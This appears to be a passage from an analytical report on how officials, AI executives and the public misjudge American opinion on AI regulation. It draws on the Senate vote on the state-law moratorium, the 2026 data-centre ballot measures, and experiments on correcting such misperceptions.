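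Leaders who thought Americans were isolationist in general made larger errors about this case. Leaders' jobs and the media they followed didn't consistently predict the size of their errors. Members of the public also underestimated how many other Americans would approve, but their estimates were about 15 points closer than the leaders'.

A 2004 theory by the psychologist Daniel Ames can explain why some officials overestimate agreement while others underestimate it. People tend to project their own views onto groups they consider similar to themselves and to rely on stereotypes about groups they consider different. Foreign policy specialists often think of the public as uninformed about world affairs, so they can easily stereotype voters as isolationist. A politician thinking about loyal supporters is more likely to project their own views onto them.

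Both habits can operate at once. Suppose a stereotype shifts every official's guess by *s* points, while projection raises supporters' guesses by *c* points and lowers opponents' guesses by the same amount. If a share *q* of the officials support the policy, then

*misperception gap = s + c(2q − 1)*

If 80% of officials favour a policy and projection shifts each official's guess of public support 12 points toward their own view, the average guess will be about 7 points too high (12 × (0.8 − 0.2)). If a stereotype also lowered every guess by 20 points, the average would be about 13 points too low.

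Under the formula, projection seems to explain only part of congressional staff's errors about constituents' support for gun checks. The errors of staff who supported the checks and those who opposed them differed by 36 points, so *c* was 18. Even the supporters guessed too low on average, so something else must have lowered everyone's guess by more than 18 points. It could have been a stereotype of gun owners, pressure from lobbyists or caution.

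### What officials think about AI

No study appears to have asked policymakers to estimate public opinion on AI, so the size and direction of their error are unknown. Extrapolating from the other issues would be risky, because officials may project their own views onto voters if they think voters are like themselves, or rely on a stereotype if they think voters know nothing about AI.

Several surveys have asked officials for their own opinions, which at least indicate what they would project onto their constituents. In a Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, 86% said that the government should regulate AI rather than leave it to private industry. The figure was 77% among aides to Republicans and 96% among aides to Democrats. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* doesn't give the number of respondents and says that the 86% is an average of the two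 party figures. If the other results are right, the share of all respondents must be at least 88%, because 88% of aides over 30 and 94% of younger ones gave the same answer. Aides to Democrats would then have to make up at least 58% of the sample.

Aides were less united on who in government should write the rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported in February that 57% of aides in another Capitol Pulse survey wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation. According to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 37% wanted only federal regulation, President Trump's position, and the two parties' aides supported a mixture at almost the same rate. The word "reasonable" may have made the mixed option more attractive.

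Lobbyists and congressional staff differ on who should regulate AI. In a March survey in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026), 71% of leaders in Washington's lobbying industry wanted Congress to be the main regulator, and 26% wanted federal and state authorities to share the job equally. Aides who ask lobbyists what constituents think of state AI laws could therefore hear more opposition than they would from their own colleagues.

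Officials outside Congress also tend to favour regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. A majority of local policymakers supported government oversight, and they expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation as well as innovation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of state legislators, found broad support for regulation in both parties early in AI policymaking, even for the more controversial types.

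Federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed by the consultancy Penta in 2026 named AI more often than any other area as the one most in need of additional federal regulation (*What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, 2026). An official who assumed voters shared this view would probably be right about what the majority wants, since most Americans also want more regulation, but could still be far off on the percentage or on how much voters care.

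### Where policymakers get their information

Politicians say they learn little about public opinion from social media. *How politicians learn about public opinion* (Walgrave and Soontjens, 2023) analysed answers from 775 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. In 2018, each ranked eight sources by how useful they were for finding out what the public wants. A higher score in the table means a more useful source.

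| Source | Average score (1 to 8) |
|---|---|
| Direct contact with citizens | 6.34 |
| Traditional news media | 5.71 |
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 5.06 |
| Social movements and interest groups | 4.96 |
| Messages on social media | 3.90 |
| Polls by other organisations | 3.76 |
| Polls by the politician's own party | 3.70 |
| Talking to journalists | 2.56 |

Polls ranked near the bottom of the list, although they are the only source on it designed to represent everyone. Their low ranking may be partly because no polls exist on many issues. Politicians preferred to talk to citizens, but the citizens who contact them tend to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics than average.

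Social media may influence politicians more than its low score suggests. Politicians may be no better than reporters at recognising what affects their judgement. They also ranked traditional news second, and even a politician who never opens X can come across its users' views in news coverage. None of the five countries was the United States, and the survey is eight years old.

More recently, Avoq, a lobbying and communications firm, surveyed policy insiders in Washington for its *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026). Republicans in Trump's MAGA movement favoured X and search engines, Democrats read more news sites, and other Republicans relied more on newsletters. MAGA insiders followed Elon Musk, whose companies own X and develop AI, more than any other opinion leader. X may therefore influence their impression of public opinion on AI more than it influences other insiders' impressions, but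 Avoq didn't ask respondents what they thought the public believed.

*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how governments consult citizens on AI, argues that officials rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in the technology for their knowledge of it. But in an experiment described in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), US state legislators engaged as much with researchers' emails about AI's social and ethical effects as with those about economics and geopolitics.

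Chatbots are becoming another source of information. Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Daily AI use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%). Forty-two percent used AI for background research on policies and issues, but Penta didn't ask whether anyone used a chatbot to find out what voters think.

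The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that lawmakers and staff use AI to sort constituent mail. House guidance forbids them to enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case where Congress had enforced them.

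Congressional offices sort constituent mail into tallies that they use when deciding how to vote. A constituent might write that they support national AI rules as long as states can keep stricter ones. If a bill would override state laws, a chatbot sorting the mail could count that letter as for or against the bill, and a member who saw only the totals wouldn't know how it was counted.

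## Votes on AI that tested claims about public opinion

In 2025 and 2026, the US Senate and the residents of several dozen towns voted on AI questions on which campaigners had already made claims about public opinion. The results mostly favoured those who had said the public wanted limits on AI. Nobody has asked officials to estimate what voters think about AI, and it is harder to tell from the votes whether the losing side had misjudged the public or simply wanted something else.

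### The ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a clause to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The clause would have blocked many existing and proposed state laws, including rules on sexual and political deepfakes (Duffy, *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*). Its backers included Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

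The clause's opponents made the boldest claim about public opinion. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), James Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group, said that "the American people hate it". The group had commissioned Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters, and 59% opposed the clause. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The group also publicised a petition in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. Its signatories were about one in 4,500 adults, so the poll was much better evidence of public opinion.

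According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, the moratorium's supporters argued that the United States had to develop AI quickly to compete with China, that state rules could hamper this, and that federal rules would eventually replace state ones anyway. These arguments didn't rest on public opinion, so they could be true even if most voters disliked the policy.

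The institute, a think tank whose scholars had criticised the clause, ran its own poll with YouGov on 18 June. It asked 763 people who voted in 2024 whether Congress should block states from regulating AI for ten years. Of these, 55% were opposed, 18% in favour and 27% unsure. Among Trump voters, opponents also outnumbered supporters by more than 20 points.

"Hate" was still an exaggeration. The institute wrote that Americans had been unaware of the clause when the House passed it, and only 36% strongly opposed it when the pollster described it to them. The sponsors of both polls also wanted the clause removed. The institute's question mentioned neither China nor a future federal law, and 81% of Echelon's respondents endorsed a statement that included the words "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which is hard to disagree with. Voters were much more evenly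 divided when Napolitan News Service asked them to weigh the risks of limited regulation against the risk of losing to China. The polls are good evidence that most people with an opinion opposed the ban, but weaker evidence of how large that majority was.

### What a 99–1 vote measures

The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Among voters who took a side in the institute's poll, about 75% opposed the clause. Anyone who took the Senate vote as a measure of public opinion would have overestimated opposition by about 24 points.

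Some of those 99 votes came from senators who had tried to keep a version of the ban. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed to cut it to five years for states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal AI funding. Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, reports that this version was also unpopular, and Blackburn then co-sponsored the amendment to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz must have voted against a policy he had just been negotiating to save. Once the ban was certain to fail, senators who still liked it had little reason to support it publicly.

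Tillis had announced days earlier that he would not seek re-election, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". A senator who is not running again can knowingly vote against what voters want.

The House vote in May doesn't show that its members had misread the public either, since they were voting on an entire budget. Politicians often leave popular policies alone for years. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gives marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples of ideas that had majority support in polls long before politicians began drafting laws. (Members of Congress have an obvious reason to dislike term limits, however well they understand the polls.)

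### Executives and the "doomer narrative"

Company leaders seem more likely than senators to have been genuinely mistaken about public opinion. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reported that executives at several leading AI companies had told its reporters they were "surprised by the negative opinions" and saw AI as just as inevitable as the internet. By then, Pew had found for three years that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios didn't say how many executives were surprised, who they were or when they had spoken, and none of them gave a figure for what they had expected.

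Axios named one executive, Rahul Vohra of Superhuman Mail, which makes an AI-powered email assistant. After hearing about AI's poor polling, Vohra replied, "We don't really see that." This may be true of the company's customers, since heavy users of AI are far less negative about it than people who don't use it. An executive who judges public opinion by customers could badly underestimate the hostility to AI without ever looking at social media.

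Harrison Dupré's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* adds public remarks by better-known executives. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a February 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star, quotes other executives. The remarks concern quite different things.

| Executive | Remark | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Critics are winning "the battle of narratives" | Why people are hostile |
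| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The spread of AI feels "surprisingly slow" | How fast people adopt AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | There are "so many cynics" who find AI "underwhelming" | How good AI is |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | AI could lose its "social permission" to use so much energy | What people will put up with |

Altman was surprised by slow adoption, which isn't the same as dislike. Huang and Nadella knew that the public had doubts. If Huang was wrong, it was about the cause of those doubts. He blamed "very well-respected people" for spreading a "doomer narrative" of the end of the world, and said it was scaring people away from investing in AI.

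That explanation doesn't fit the polls well. Americans expect AI to harm privacy, children and jobs, and warnings about extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages people found compelling. Huang isn't entirely wrong, since The Star cites a YouGov survey in which more than a third of respondents were concerned that AI would end human life. But as Harrison Dupré points out, many industry leaders have also talked at length about extinction. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, also has a commercial reason to blame public hostility on a few critics rather than on the industry's conduct.

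At least one leading company, Anthropic, had the data. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov, enough to report results for every state. If its executives were among those who later expressed surprise, the reason can't have been a lack of information.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

Anthropic has also compared its employees with the public on their expectations of AI rather than their approval of it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

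A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Adults could choose "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. Staff could not, but they could skip questions. Sacher and colleagues excluded the "don't know" answers. Including them would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%, so it can change by several points in a month.

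The 52-point difference between staff and the public on Nobel-level discoveries doesn't measure misperception, because each group gave only its own forecast. An employee could expect rapid progress and know that most people don't. Sacher and colleagues could measure misperception among staff by asking them to predict the public's answers.

The results also give executives little reason to hope that hostility will fade as people learn what AI can do. In both groups, and to about the same degree, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If Americans came to share the staff's forecasts, they might well become more worried about jobs.

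### Forty-one measures on data centres

On the morning of the November 2026 midterm elections, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called them the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. The clearest results came from local ballots. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict data centres, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

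The measures varied widely. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 were in Ohio, where four communities banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. Some of the seven in Illinois were advisory questions. One in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, whether or not it is a data centre.

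The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. Political Wire quotes a Bloomberg headline that described one town as voting in favour of data centres, but Harwood's voters may just have disliked the additional paperwork.

A moderate majority can win 40 of 41 votes if it exists in almost every town. In the Annenberg survey, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Suppose that opposition is normally distributed across the towns that voted, with a mean of 61% and a standard deviation of 6 points. Opponents would lose only in towns where opposition was at least 11 points, or 1.8 standard deviations, below average. They would win in about 97% of towns, or about 40 out of 41.

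These towns also weren't a random selection. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody has proposed a data centre or expects a proposal, and opponents have organised. Towns that would welcome one have less reason to hold a vote. The results also leave out people who didn't vote, although an NBC News exit poll and the surveys of all adults point in the same direction. In the exit poll, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

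The measures were also not about AI safety. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise among voters' worries, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. A resident who uses a chatbot every day could vote for a ban, and one who fears superintelligence could vote against it for the property tax revenue.

That makes it hard to accept the conclusion of Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, that the polling "proved correct: voters hate unchecked AI". Some of the polls they may have had in mind asked whether people wanted guardrails on AI, a question that none of the 41 measures put to voters. Early in the year, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reported that 81% of likely voters in competitive races wanted them. The institute campaigns for government oversight of AI and used online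 panels, but other polls also show large majorities for regulation.

### How far AI decided the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and analysts disagreed about how much AI contributed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) credited the cost of living, the war in Iran and unease about deportations. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

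The exit poll seems to support The Information, since 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters can call any number of issues a major factor, and in Puck's June survey only 1% named AI as the country's biggest issue. The explanations also overlap, because someone angry about an electricity bill might blame a data centre, and would then count as evidence for both GZERO Media's explanation (the cost of living) and The Information's (anxiety about AI).

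Results in individual races are even harder to interpret. Hashim notes that Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, entered only one competitive race, in South Carolina, and its candidate lost. That race was one of many that Democrats unexpectedly won, so the candidate might have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Misjudging the public or overruling it

Gina Hinojosa beat Texas Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data centre construction and promising a moratorium. Stanciuc reports that on 21 September, six weeks before the election, Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He apparently lost despite having noticed how voters felt, perhaps too late.

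Misjudgement is more plausible in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre. Residents banned data centres and voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Those officials may have thought most residents agreed with them. Or they may have known most did not, and decided the investment was worth the risk or that opinion would improve once the money arrived. The recall is consistent with either explanation.

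Recording officials' predictions before a vote would show whether they misjudged public opinion or knowingly overruled it. If 60% of a town's voters approve a ban, a commissioner who had predicted 40% misjudged the town by 20 points, while one who had predicted 60% and still supported the project chose to overrule the voters. The predictions would have to be confidential, because politicians have reasons to exaggerate public support beforehand and to claim ignorance afterwards.

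The behaviour of officials and companies is weaker evidence of whether they misjudged public opinion. A reliable poll should make officials reconsider if they have misjudged the public, but not if they don't care what the public thinks. But an official might also change course because the poll has shown opponents where to attack. Companies' investments are a little more informative, since a developer that expects to lose a local fight has good reason to build elsewhere. Axios cites data from the research service Heatmap Pro showing that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. At least some of them had understood the public mood months before the elections.

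Even a clear misjudgement by officials wouldn't show that online discourse had misled them. In a small city, a commissioner probably hears more about a data centre at public hearings and from neighbours than on X. Nobody appears to have asked the officials in Piqua to predict the result beforehand, and they can't give an unbiased guess now that they know it.

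## What happens when people are told what others think

In survey experiments, people who are shown what others actually think usually correct their guesses, but their own opinions and behaviour change much less. Very little of this research concerns AI, and the most direct study is about people's willingness to use AI, not its dangers.

### Guesses about how others feel about AI

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology* in June, reports a survey of 309 people, laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants, and a statistical analysis combining the results. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to use it themselves. Part of this effect came through their beliefs about how risky AI was and how likely it was to produce the results they wanted.

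The effects were medium-sized. By convention, a medium difference between two groups is about half a standard deviation, so a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other about 64% of the time. If each experiment compared two groups of about 125 people, the 95% confidence interval for such a difference would be about 0.25 to 0.75 standard deviations. A single experiment of this size is therefore imprecise, and the agreement between the experiments matters more. The result also fits earlier research. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) point out in *Would I regret being different?* that social norms can reduce "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to rely on a computer's judgement.

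None of this shows how people judge others' opinions on AI safety. Many Americans happily use chatbots and still want strict rules for the companies that make them. People could also underestimate enthusiasm for AI in a country where most people are worried about it.

The direction of the error may depend on who is guessing. Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025) report in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* that 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, a view that only 31% of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) shared. The 76% is the share of executives who held this belief, not their average guess, so the 45-point difference isn't a misperception gap. Still, these executives seem to have made the same mistake as the AI company leaders who told Axios that the public's hostility surprised them.

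In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans. Respondents tended to think that ChatGPT would benefit them more than other people, and that they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. The further they placed their own abilities above other people's, the less they supported government regulation. But these were guesses about other people's abilities, so they don't show how much public support respondents thought regulation had. Studies that measure that, or how worried people think others are about AI risk, are hard to find.

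### Policies for future generations

The closest parallel is a study of policies that, like many proposals on AI, aim to prevent long-term harm. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such policies, including a retirement age of 75 for federal judges, reports on the long-term effects of laws, and a shift to renewable energy, but none about AI.

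In July 2024, 1,000 US adults rated the policies, and between 70% and 87% at least somewhat supported each one. A few weeks later, another 1,000 adults guessed what share of Americans supported each policy. Average support was about 80%, but the average guess was about 41%, an underestimate of roughly 38 points. Democrats and Republicans underestimated support by similar amounts.

Cautious guessing could explain up to 30 of those points, but not the other eight or so. The questions may also have inflated support, because they had no neutral option and some of the policies were hard to oppose, such as a committee to make sure that spending on behalf of future generations is honest and successful. Fiore Law and colleagues concede that support might be lower if the questions mentioned costs. A respondent who imagined how Americans would react to a real bill could reasonably have guessed a lower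 figure.

Few of these policies attract much online argument, so that isn't an obvious cause of this error. Fiore Law and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that when a government does nothing, people may find it easier to assume that the public doesn't care than to accept that the political system isn't working. If they are right, people might also take slow progress on AI legislation as a sign that few voters want such laws, even if they never read a post about AI.

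Fiore Law and colleagues then tested a correction on 796 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone estimated the support for ten policies whose popularity people had badly underestimated. Half the participants then saw bar graphs of the real figures. Everyone estimated support again and gave their own views.

The average estimate rose from 52% to 76% among people who saw the graphs, and was 50% among those who didn't. People who saw the graphs also supported the policies more strongly themselves, averaging 5.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 for those who didn't. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the graphs would be the stronger supporter about 60% of the time.

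Several things make this result less impressive. A starting estimate of 52% is what people would say if they knew nothing, so the experiment may have filled a gap in their knowledge rather than corrected a firm belief. People gave their own views straight after seeing the graphs and may have realised what the researchers hoped to find. Fiore Law and colleagues also tested the bar graphs only on Prolific users, who may have been unusually easy to influence. In another test, the researchers asked people to imagine breaking a glass bottle on a path where a child might later walk, and to think about what they owed to people in the future. This increased support for the policies by 0.21 standard deviations among Prolific users, but by only 0.06 in a nationally representative sample, an effect that could easily be chance.

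Fiore Law, Young and Syropoulos found smaller errors in a related pair of surveys, *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*. The average American felt some moral concern for people up to 28 generations ahead, but guessed that other Americans' concern ended after 21. Fiore Law and colleagues suggest that correcting such errors could build support for policies such as limits on dangerous AI systems, but they didn't test a correction.

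### What climate research found

Researchers have studied second-order beliefs about climate change for longer. In 2019 Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley published six surveys of the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All of these groups underestimated how common pro-climate views were, and people's guesses leaned towards their own opinions. In an experiment, people supported climate policies more after they updated their beliefs about others' views.

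A larger test was less encouraging. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries in the autumn of 2022 for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025). Respondents guessed what percentage of people held each of five opinions, from "mainly human-caused" to "not changing" and "don't know". The researchers compared these guesses with a 2020 YouGov survey. The table gives the combined share who think people are mainly or partly responsible, for five of the countries.

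| Country | Real share | Average guess | Misperception gap | People who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 88% | 67% | −21 points | 59% |
| Germany | 83% | 66% | −17 points | 70% |
| China | 87% | 74% | −13 points | 48% |
| India | 78% | 66% | −12 points | 51% |
| Indonesia | 71% | 64% | −8 points | 48% |

The format of the question probably contributed to the gap. A respondent who had no idea and split 100% evenly among the five answers would give the two human-caused options only 40% combined. People in every country also overestimated the share of their compatriots who thought the climate wasn't changing. The real figure was 2% to 5%, and their estimates were 6 to 11 points too high. They may have been reluctant to put any answer close to zero.

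Geiger and colleagues then showed a random half of the respondents the real figures for their country. Among people who accepted human-caused climate change, those who saw the figures were slightly more willing to express their opinion, by 0.05 standard deviations. The 90% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) was −0.02 to 0.11. With an effect that small, a random person who saw the figures would be more willing than one who didn't about 51% of the time. Seeing the figures had practically no effect on whether people would change how they live, how much priority they wanted the government to give climate change, or whether they thought their country's citizens could prevent the harm together.

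The figures did change what people believed about others, at least in Brazil. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who saw the real figures estimated the consensus about 11 points higher than those who didn't. So changing that belief probably had little effect on anything else.

### Experiments on officials

Politicians are a more promising target, because their beliefs about voters bear directly on their work. One experiment did change their attitudes. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports on 534 US state legislators. They were less hostile to the other party than the public was, and less willing to support undemocratic practices or partisan violence. But they vastly overestimated how common these attitudes were among the other party's voters, while making no such error about their own.

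Legislators randomly chosen to receive accurate information about the other party's voters reported significantly less support for undemocratic practices. They were also less hostile to the other party, but that difference was only marginally significant. The first effect probably occurred because legislators who think the other side is ready to break the rules have an excuse to break them first, and the correction removes that excuse. The experiment measured what legislators said in a survey, not how they voted.

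In *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, Pereira combined six waves of surveys of Swedish members of parliament with surveys of the public. The politicians' beliefs about voters' policy preferences reflected their own positions and the preferences of privileged voters too strongly. In a separate experiment with Swiss representatives, Pereira reduced these errors by encouraging more balanced contact with voters. This remedy addresses the cause, an unrepresentative selection of voices, and doesn't require a poll on every issue.

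The most realistic test had the most discouraging results. In two field experiments, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to use an online dashboard showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, despite repeated efforts to reach them, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

Participants in a survey experiment have to look at the figures before they can continue, while legislators can ignore an email. Even the roughly 260 legislators who opened the dashboard may have glanced at it and forgotten the numbers. Staff do much of the work of judging opinion in Congress, so a dashboard for members might not reach the people whose guesses matter most.

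### Why results differ

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, is too sweeping when it claims that revealing true beliefs rapidly changes behaviour. It cites two works on people as evidence, but one of them, Perkins and Berkowitz (1986), is best known for measuring students' misperceptions about drinking, not for correcting them. Geiger and colleagues told thousands of people what others really thought, and this changed very little.

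How closely the corrected belief matches the measured outcome seems to matter a lot. Fiore Law and colleagues gave people figures on support for ten policies, then asked them about the same ten. Geiger and colleagues gave people figures on what others think causes climate change, then asked them about lifestyles and government priorities. A Brazilian who learns that most Brazilians blame human activity still doesn't know whether the neighbours would give up their cars.

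A correction can also have little effect on people who weren't wrong. Bar graphs that raise estimates by 26 points have more room to produce an effect than a message that raises them by 11. In China and Indonesia, fewer than half of the respondents had guessed too low, so the average error came from a minority whose guesses were far too low. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies found larger effects because many of them used invented figures that exaggerated the consensus.

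Corrections probably work best on people whose choice depends on what others will do. The students who held back from protesting against Princeton's keg ban may have expected few others to join them. The legislators may have tolerated rule-breaking because they expected the other side to break the rules. Some people in AI debates are in a similar position, such as a researcher who would sign a statement only if colleagues would too. The number of people who favour AI regulation is much less relevant to someone who opposes it because they think it will slow medical research.

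### What a correction on AI would need

Any correction would need a figure that people on both sides accept. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans for more regulation. Conservative readers might dismiss this figure because Navigator is a progressive project. The Annenberg survey found a majority of about the same size, so a message that cited both polls would be harder to dismiss.

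The choice of question matters as much as the choice of pollster. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, but which also found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage it. A campaigner who publicised only the first figure would correct one false impression but might create another, that voters trust the government to slow AI down. To prevent such selective reporting, researchers could publish their questions before collecting answers.

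Anyone trying to correct a misperception about support for AI regulation would first have to measure what people currently guess that support to be. In 2022, natural language processing researchers were almost exactly right, on average, about how many of their colleagues found an AI catastrophe plausible, so publicising the real figure would have taught them little.

The group needs a clear definition too. "Experts" could mean superforecasters or existential-risk specialists, and the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ more than tenfold. People also respond more to a consensus among those they identify with, according to research that Geiger and colleagues cite. Machine learning researchers might therefore care more about a survey of authors at their own conference than about a survey of alignment researchers.

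Finally, the surveys would have to be regular, as AE Studio has proposed for the alignment community. Geiger and colleagues describe a study published in 2013 in which about 40% of the Australians surveyed thought climate change had natural causes, and people underestimated how common that view was. In more recent surveys, only 5% to 18% of people in Australia and elsewhere held it, and respondents in nine of Geiger's 11 countries overestimated it. Correcting them with the old number would have made their error worse. Opinion on AI can change faster. Navigator's 66% was six points higher than in December 2025, and chance alone could account for a difference of only about four points between two random samples of 1,000 people.

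A trial of such a correction would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, researchers need about

*people per group = 15.7 / d²*

Detecting an effect of 0.37, as in the bar-graph experiment, would take about 115 people per group, while detecting one of 0.05, as in the climate study, would take about 6,300. A trial could also ask people how often they read about AI on X or in forums, to test whether those who read more start with larger errors about what others think. The studies of future generations and climate change didn't test this.

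### Pressure to agree

One objection is that publicising a majority view pressures the minority to conform. The bar graphs contained no arguments for any policy, yet people who saw them became more supportive. Some may have reasoned that a policy with 80% support probably has merit, but others may just have wanted to agree with the majority, and the experiment can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues note that people who doubt climate change may become less willing to discuss it when they learn how few people share their opinion.

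Telling researchers what their colleagues think could do real damage. In 2022, language researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed in scaling. If someone had publicised the true figure, some of the believers might have kept quiet about an approach that later produced much of the field's progress.

Repeated surveys could make the problem worse, because later surveys would partly measure the influence of earlier ones. Suppose 66% of people support a policy, and each time a survey makes the news, one in ten of the remaining opponents switches sides. Support rises to 69%, then 72%, then 75%, although nobody has heard a new argument. Companies could use the same effect to sell products. According to the June 2026 study of attitudes to AI, correcting people's perceptions may promote acceptance of AI, so a company that wants more customers has a reason to publicise whichever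 poll shows the most enthusiasm.

The best reply is that people already feel pressure to conform, and without accurate figures they conform to whatever majority they imagine, as the men at Princeton did. Accurate figures at least show them what the majority actually thinks. But this reply only works where people misjudge what others think. If they already guess correctly, publishing the figures adds to the pressure without correcting anything.

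Conformity is more of a problem among researchers than among elected officials, whose job includes responding to what voters want. When researchers change their position after learning what colleagues think, the next survey of experts becomes less informative. Survey organisers could reduce this problem by collecting everyone's answers before publishing any results, and by publishing the minority's reasons along with the percentages.
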